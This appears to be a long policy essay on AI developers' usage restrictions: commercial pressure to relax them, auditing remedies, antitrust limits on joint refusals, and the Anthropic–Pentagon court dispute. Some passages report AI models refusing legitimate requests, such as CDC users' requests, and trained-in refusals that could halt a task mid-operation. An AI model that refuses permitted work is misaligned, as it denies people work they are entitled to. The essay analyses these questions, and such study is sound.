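Four developers thus relaxed limits on military or intelligence work within 13 months. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies removed an obstacle and then received the business, which fits a commercial explanation. But $200 million was about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue that year, so the contract alone is a weak motive. The developers may have cared more about later contracts or good relations with the government. They may also have been sincere in saying that democracies need AI for their defence.

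Sales explain Meta's decision less well, because the company gave Llama away. Politics probably mattered more. Three days before the decision, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on a Llama model, so Meta could be accused of helping China while refusing to help its own country. Google had made its promise in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, but employees could not stop the company from withdrawing it seven years later.

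A developer can yield to customers without being captured by them, as Anthropic's change on political content shows. Users had complained that the old rule stopped legitimate work, and the new rule still forbids deception. The company later relaxed Fable's biology safeguards after similar complaints. A developer that ignored paying customers would miss one of its best sources of information about over-refusal. Anthropic's decision on Chinese-owned companies is the best evidence against a purely commercial account of its policies. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But it also fit Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on AI exports to China, so political aims may have played a part.

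The record therefore does not show that customers' money caused these changes, but a developer could make that explanation easier to test by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a rule. If it then relaxed the rule without that evidence, just before signing a large contract, outsiders would have good reason to suspect capture. They should be less suspicious if a change helps small customers as much as large ones.

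### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to **separate sales from enforcement**. The staff who judge a customer's use would not report to the sales department, earn bonuses from sales or know how much the customer pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison from a credit-rating agency, a firm that grades how likely borrowers are to repay. A team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debts more accurately than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The evidence on auditors is less clear. Cunningham notes that studies disagree on whether consulting harms auditors' independence. Separation costs little and addresses the account manager's conflict of interest, but it cannot stop senior executives, who answer for both departments, from changing the rule.

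A developer can also **publish its exceptions**, including what each permits, why the developer granted it and when it expires. If naming a customer would reveal a secret, the developer could describe the type of customer instead. No study shows that publication by itself makes AI developers more consistent. The PCAOB's experience offers some indirect support. It has to publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor, and without those reports Kramer could not have questioned the sudden fall to 8%. Publication also needs readers with some power to respond. In Gujarat, plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the previous year.

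**Outside audit** goes further, because an auditor can see what the developer does not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential records and interviews with staff. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers could not shop for a lenient auditor. They would also have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on developers, and for a body like the PCAOB to supervise them. It sets out four levels of assurance. The two highest are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer.

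These safeguards matter because an AI auditor could repeat Andersen's mistakes. Langenbucher warns that new auditing firms have little reputation to lose, so they have good reason to approve any client that pays. They also lack settled standards, since experts still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" mean. Langenbucher would require auditors to publish their methods and give each client a short certificate or score, so outsiders could compare standards without seeing clients' secrets.

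The Gujarat results support using auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor directly pays. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors at random and repeat some of their work. This remedy has the strongest evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from a very different setting. A second visit can check a pollution reading, but honest people may disagree about whether a lawful use deserves refusal. The auditor can still check whether the developer followed its own rules. For example, reviewers who do not know who the customers are could re-examine 200 confirmed breaches by large customers and 200 by small ones. If the developer excused 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the reviewers would have excused 20 of each, the developer is probably favouring customers who pay more. Such an audit would detect unequal treatment but not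 a bad rule applied equally to everyone.

Cunningham proposes to **reward good gatekeeping**. Most reforms, including strict liability, make failure more expensive. That can discourage gatekeepers from taking on useful work, and auditors have long resisted any promise to look for fraud because they could then be sued for missing it. In Cunningham's model, a gatekeeper stays honest if

B < C + G,

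where B is the benefit of going along with the client, C is the expected cost of being caught and G is a reward for stopping the misconduct. The partner in the earlier example would lose $600,000 by giving up the client. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $200,000, so the reward must be more than $400,000. That is expensive for one decision, but the firm could reduce B instead by making sure that no partner depends on a single client.

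The health-care frauds and the Gujarat bonuses both suggest that rewards work, although neither isolates the effect of rewards. Much depends on what is rewarded. Cunningham acknowledges that auditors might drop responsible clients to look strict. Similarly, an AI developer that paid staff for each refusal would get more refusals, including of harmless work. It would do better to copy Gujarat and pay for accuracy, measured by independent reviews of both refused and permitted uses. It should also protect and reward employees who report that a sale has overridden a rule, since they will probably know long before an outside auditor does.

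## Holding a line when competitors will sell: joint refusals and antitrust law

When one developer refuses a sale, a rival may make it instead. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, for example, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Developers could prevent this by agreeing that none of them will sell, but antitrust law often forbids such agreements between competitors.

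### Why a lone refusal is unstable

Suppose two developers could each supply a model for a lawful use that both dislike. The contract is worth 10, and they split it if both supply the model. Each supplier loses 3 through lost staff and damaged reputation. Each developer also counts a loss of 4 if anyone supplies the model, because it cares about the harm. The table gives the first developer's result, then the second's.

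| | Second refuses | Second sells |
|---|---|---|
| **First refuses** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **First sells** | 3, −4 | −2, −2 |

If the second developer refuses, the first gets 3 by selling and 0 by refusing. If the second sells, the first gets −2 by selling and −4 by refusing. The first does better by selling in either case, and the second faces the same choice. Both therefore sell and get −2, though each would get 0 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies that want to slow development but fear their rivals won't.

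The dilemma depends on the numbers. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | What each developer does |
|---|---|
| Contract worth less than 6 | Refuses, whatever the other does |
| Selling costs more than 6 | Refuses, whatever the other does |
| Loss from the harm above 7 | Refuses if it expects the other to refuse, otherwise sells |
| Contract worth more than 14, or loss from the harm below 2 | Sells, and both prefer this to joint refusal |

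If a developer's rival sells, the harm happens anyway, so caring more about the harm is not enough to make the developer refuse. But a developer that cares enough is not tempted to sell first, so two such developers will both refuse if each trusts the other to do the same.

A developer could also gain from refusing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices attract recruits and rivals copy them to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In the example, a benefit of more than 3 would make refusal the better choice whatever the rival did. But recruits may reward a developer only for being better than its rivals. If the benefit disappears when both refuse, it can persuade one developer to refuse alone, but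 the other still sells.

Developers may also refuse to sell if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each refuses until the other sells, and then sells every year afterwards. A developer that sells first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better by refusing if it values each year's results at more than 60% of the previous year's. If the sale stays secret for a year, the seller gains 3 twice and the threshold rises to about 77%. Mutual restraint is therefore harder to sustain for classified contracts, which rivals may never learn about.

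More competitors make restraint even harder. With five developers and the original numbers, three would sell, and the customer needs only one. The other two would refuse, since a fourth seller's share of the contract would be 2.5, less than the 3 that selling costs.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, gives an example of developers' reluctance to act first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident the others would follow.

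### How American law treats a joint refusal

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits *agreements* that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output normally fall into this category. Agreements to refuse to deal with someone, known as group boycotts, sometimes do.

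The closest precedent for refusing a lawful use comes from the dress industry. In the 1930s, American designers generally had no legal right to stop others from copying their designs, so members of the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to supply shops that sold copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops and held hearings for those it accused. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and compared the guild to an "extra-governmental agency". The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying had been unlawful.

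AI developers who jointly refused a lawful use would also be making and enforcing their own law. They could reply that they would be giving up sales, while the guild was protecting its members' sales from cheaper competitors. But a good motive may not help them much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. Developers could argue that their agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition to sell AI for surveillance is too dangerous to allow.

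The Court later became more lenient towards some boycotts. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that this was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Three small AI developers that jointly refused a customer might benefit from this ruling, but the customer could go to a larger one. An agreement among all the leading developers would be much more effective, but also much easier to challenge in court.

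In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., and had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The Court held the boycott illegal per se and rejected the argument that it was political expression. It distinguished the case from a constitutionally protected civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because the lawyers wanted more money for themselves. Developers who give up revenue look more like the civil-rights campaigners in this respect, but the campaigners were mostly customers seeking equal treatment, not competing suppliers.

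A court might also look to *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers might misjudge patients' needs from X-rays alone. The Court said that the per se rule for boycotts generally applies to powerful firms that punish a customer or supplier for dealing with a competitor. Developers who refuse to analyse location records would not be doing that. But the dentists still lost under the rule of reason, and a court could treat the developers' agreement as a limit on output rather than a boycott. Felstead notes that a company could spend years in litigation and face treble damages, three times the harm it caused. Many company lawyers would advise against the risk even if they expected to win.

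The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has recently taken an interest in joint refusals over lawful speech. In 2025 it let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival, Interpublic, under an order that bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers can still choose where their own advertisements appear. Omnicom accepted the order so that it could complete the merger, so no court decided whether such a boycott would be illegal. Even so, AI developers that agreed with each other not to serve political campaigns would probably attract the FTC's attention, especially if one political party relied on their models more than the other.

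### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The EU's highest court applied it to gatekeepers in 2013. Three large Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them and needed the accounts to do business. When the Slovak competition authority fined them, one bank argued that Akcenta had been operating illegally. The court rejected this defence because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities. AI developers will struggle to justify jointly refusing a law-abiding customer, since even alleged illegality did not excuse the banks' joint refusal of a competitor.

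The EU treaty allows a restrictive agreement that brings economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also allow some agreements on social aims, including human rights. Companies are generally allowed to agree to respect a precise ban in a binding treaty, such as one on child labour, even where a country enforces it poorly. An agreement not to help anyone make biological weapons might qualify, since a treaty bans them, but one not to analyse purchased location records probably would not, because no treaty clearly bans that.

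### The case for keeping refusals separate

Competition protects customers from a gatekeeper's mistakes. Suppose each of five developers wrongly refuses an honest customer 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is about one in three million. If they decide together, it is one in 20. Real developers probably make similar mistakes because they use similar filters, so the first figure is too low, but an honest customer is still less likely to be refused by all five if they decide separately.

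An agreement can also serve the companies that make it. Developers that agree to offer hacking tools only to verified customers could then agree on a price for verification. They could also set a standard that smaller rivals can't meet, such as permanent monitoring of every user, which no developer of an open-weight model can provide. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit similarly packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down plastic conduit, which was cheaper. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to their actions even though the association's code was meant to promote safety.

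American officials have similar suspicions about AI. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

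The main reply is that some harms can be prevented only if every supplier refuses, since a customer turned away by four developers can still buy from a fifth. An agreement among all five could stop that customer, at least until an open-weight model is as capable. If the customer wants to build a weapon that could kill a million people, stopping them is well worth a few mistaken refusals.

This argument for joint refusal is strong when a capability is extremely dangerous, few developers have it and hardly anyone needs it for honest work, but weak when people disagree about whether the use is harmful. The democratic objection to private refusals is strongest when developers refuse jointly, because voters who favour the use then have no supplier. If all five developers refuse to analyse location records, for example, a city planning bus routes may lose a useful service.

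### What developers can do without an exemption

The safest course is for each developer to publish its own policy and decide alone whether to keep it. Rivals can read the policy and adopt the same rule on their own, since American courts do not treat similar behaviour as proof of an agreement. It is safer for a developer to refuse a use outright than to promise to refuse it if its competitors do. Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, set out on a public call with analysts the terms on which it would end a price war. For this, the FTC charged it in 2006 with inviting its only major rival to collude.

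Anthropic came closer to the second form when, as Felstead recounts, it said that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for coordination among developers in democratic countries and acknowledged that some forms would be "legally challenging" without government support. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. On 18 September, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown that made subscriptions less valuable (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). Public support for an idea is much weaker evidence of coordination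 than a signed agreement, but the suit shows how quickly a joint position on safety can lead to litigation.

Developers can also write voluntary **open standards** through a body that any company may join. A standard could define "bulk tracking" and describe how to detect it, leaving each developer to decide whether to refuse it. This would help developers that want to refuse but lack the expertise. It would not stop a developer that wants the contract. If the body punished companies for ignoring the standard, it would start to resemble the dress designers' guild.

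**Sharing information** is more common. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully share. A 1925 Supreme Court decision helps them a little. It allowed cement makers to exchange details of building contracts, which helped them catch contractors who ordered more cement than their contracts entitled them to. Each cement maker still decided for itself whom to supply. Sharing a list of customers who want a *lawful* service is harder to defend, because there is no fraud to prevent. If every developer then refused everyone on the list, a court might infer a boycott.

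Companies may **lobby together** for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it ruled for railways that had campaigned against truckers. The Washington lawyers could have petitioned the city together for higher fees, so long as they kept taking cases. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Even the users suing the developers do not object to this kind of request, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But lobbying is slow, and Congress may decide to keep the use lawful.

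A **state-supervised scheme** gives more protection. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop, complying with it would not be a conspiracy. American states can also shield private agreements from federal antitrust law, but only if the state clearly intends to displace competition and actively supervises the companies. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, after it drove non-dentists out of teeth whitening. Supervision would make a joint refusal more accountable, but it is little use when the customer is the government, because a security service that wants to track opposition supporters will not approve an agreement to stop it.

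The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* of September 2026 does not create such a scheme. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

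### The proposed exemption

Uncertainty about the law increased in late 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Just Security says the withdrawal compounded the problem for AI developers. The agencies have since asked the public what new guidance should contain, and the think tank CEI wants it to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security work.

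Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, went further in July 2026. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about specified AI security risks, though this exemption would not cover boycotts or price fixing. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or *use* of AI to reduce those risks if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing, but they would not need its approval.

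The bill has some safeguards. A company defending a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. But the department would have to keep the notices secret, so a customer refused by every developer might never learn that the developers had agreed to refuse it. These customers could include independent penetration testers, whom Anthropic and OpenAI already exclude from their higher tiers, because the bill covers risks from offensive cyber weapons. Publishing a summary of each agreement would let refused customers challenge it without revealing dangerous details.

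The other risks the bill covers include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states and the loss of human control over AI. It does not list domestic surveillance or political persuasion. The bill would therefore help developers work together on dangers that most people recognize, but an agreement to refuse bulk analysis of location records would carry the same antitrust risk as it does now. That limit seems sensible, because companies should not get special permission to settle a political dispute together.

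Whether Congress should grant any exemption is still disputed. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan they describe. A letter would give developers a fairly quick answer about a specific agreement, and the department could change its mind if the agreement began to harm competition. But the letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so developers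 could still face a class action over an agreement the department had accepted.

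## Refusing a government customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can use its legal powers against the supplier, while most other customers can only complain or buy elsewhere. The Trump administration used such powers in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the administration acted legally, and the litigation was still going on in November.

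### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon used it under a looser usage policy than the public did, one that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person making the decision. The Pentagon accepted those limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and again when it awarded the company a $200 million agreement in July 2025.

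That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

Both limits went further than the law. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Constitution restricts surveillance of Americans, but agencies have bought phone location records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think it needed a warrant for records it had bought.

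Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither use, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon. But the two sides might have meant different things by "mass surveillance", and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide what the term covered.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

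Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to give up.

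Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

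Hegseth then made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The supporting risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. It described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

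Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the newer law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The table compares the two cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
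| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Left it in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Set it aside, 27 August | Upheld it 2–1, 25 September |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. In his memo, Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology when they announced their measures.

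The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin did not find this persuasive. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also said in court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it.

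Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first telling it about the accusations and letting it answer them. This mattered because the main accusation was wrong. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. It can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it. The government produced no evidence against this account and stopped relying on the accusation.

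Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage that does not cover a supplier who openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from the official negotiating the contract.

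The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, conceding that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost one of its main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

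Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that dispute and quotes the rest of the opinion. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that he did not object to it.

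The government's other examples were also fairly weak. In California, it repeatedly cited the experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

But the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under Section 4713 without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had done anything wrong. It also gave less weight than Lin did to the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, because the Pentagon would need newer models and Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one.

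On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and had let Anthropic respond afterwards. Anthropic responded, but on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she argued "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deception. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*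 (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

### Where the two rulings really conflict

The difference is partly due to the statutes. If a supplier openly trained its model never to choose targets for a weapon, Section 3252 would not apply, because the supplier is hardly an adversary subverting a system. But it is a person who has shaped a product to deny the user a function, which is enough under the majority's reading of Section 4713. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the narrower law.

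The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott by military contractors, both of which are hard to explain as decisions about what the Pentagon should buy. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

They do conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Both judges had the same memo, in which Michael complained about Anthropic's terms and its public statements. Lin's explanation better fits the email saying a deal was close, since an official who thought Anthropic's limits made Claude unsafe would have had little reason to keep negotiating over them. The majority's explanation better fits the timing, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it might have lost the contract but avoided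 the designation, though nobody can test that now.

The majority's reading of the statute is more worrying for other developers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under it nearly all of them could count as a supply-chain risk. The Secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude, so those requirements may not restrain him much.

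On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records show which threats Congress had in mind. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction had been on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided, so a higher court may still review both designations.

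### The military's best argument

Commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Testing helps less with an AI model than with a rifle, because nobody can try every request a soldier might make, and the developer replaces the model every few months. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the developer has also said it objects to some military uses, the Pentagon may reasonably wonder how the next model will handle requests close to those uses.

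The limits were also vague in some cases. A missile-defence system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and it is unclear whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said that when the two sides discussed exceptions in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible. A commander under attack would probably see it as having to ask permission from a company that no voter elected, which is a practical example of the general democratic objection to private refusals.

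Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. But an "all lawful uses" clause removes little of it. A model can refuse a lawful request by mistake even if its developer has promised to allow all of them, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The clause does give the Pentagon grounds to demand a fix, and it gives the developer less reason to train restrictions into the model.

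The argument is also stronger against limits trained into a model than against limits written into a contract. A trained limit could stop a task halfway through an operation. The two limits in dispute were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. A developer that wants to restrict a military customer should therefore put the restriction in the contract and tell the customer about every refusal it has trained into the model.

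### The supplier's best argument

Anthropic's simplest argument is that it stated its terms openly and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The Pentagon was free to do that, but it is less clear why it also needed to stop its contractors from using Claude.

Anthropic also claimed to know something about its product that the Pentagon might not. Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Even a fairly accurate model could be dangerous. Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will identify about 50 military vehicles, but it will also mistake about 100 civilian ones for military. If it attacks every vehicle it labels military, two-thirds of the vehicles it hits will be civilian. A human reviewer who catches nine in ten of those mistakes would reduce the number of civilian vehicles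 attacked from about 100 to about ten.

The Pentagon could answer that it can better measure these errors, because it knows the battlefield and can test the model on its own data. That is a good reason for the two sides to share test results, and perhaps to replace a flat ban with a required level of accuracy. An argument based on reliability should also stop applying once models are reliable enough. If a later model misidentified only one vehicle in 10,000, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse, such as a belief that a person should always take responsibility for killing.

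Anthropic's objection to surveillance depends less on the model's mistakes. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This is the argument that lawmakers never considered the use. A more accurate model makes the argument stronger because the surveillance would work better. Anthropic also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

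People with very different interests supported the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit. So did Rozenshtein, whose work on technology companies and surveillance is partly critical of companies that block lawful government powers.

### What other developers accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. The clauses it published allow "all lawful purposes" but set limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic's, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the department would not intentionally use the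 models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data it had bought. Under that wording, for example, the Pentagon could not use the models to trace a million Americans through purchased location records.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it adds nothing to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI said the agreement holds the department to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it, but the existing rules already permit some autonomous weapons. The limit on surveillance is closer to Anthropic's, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for information the models collect by accident. OpenAI also kept some technical control: it supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety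 theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

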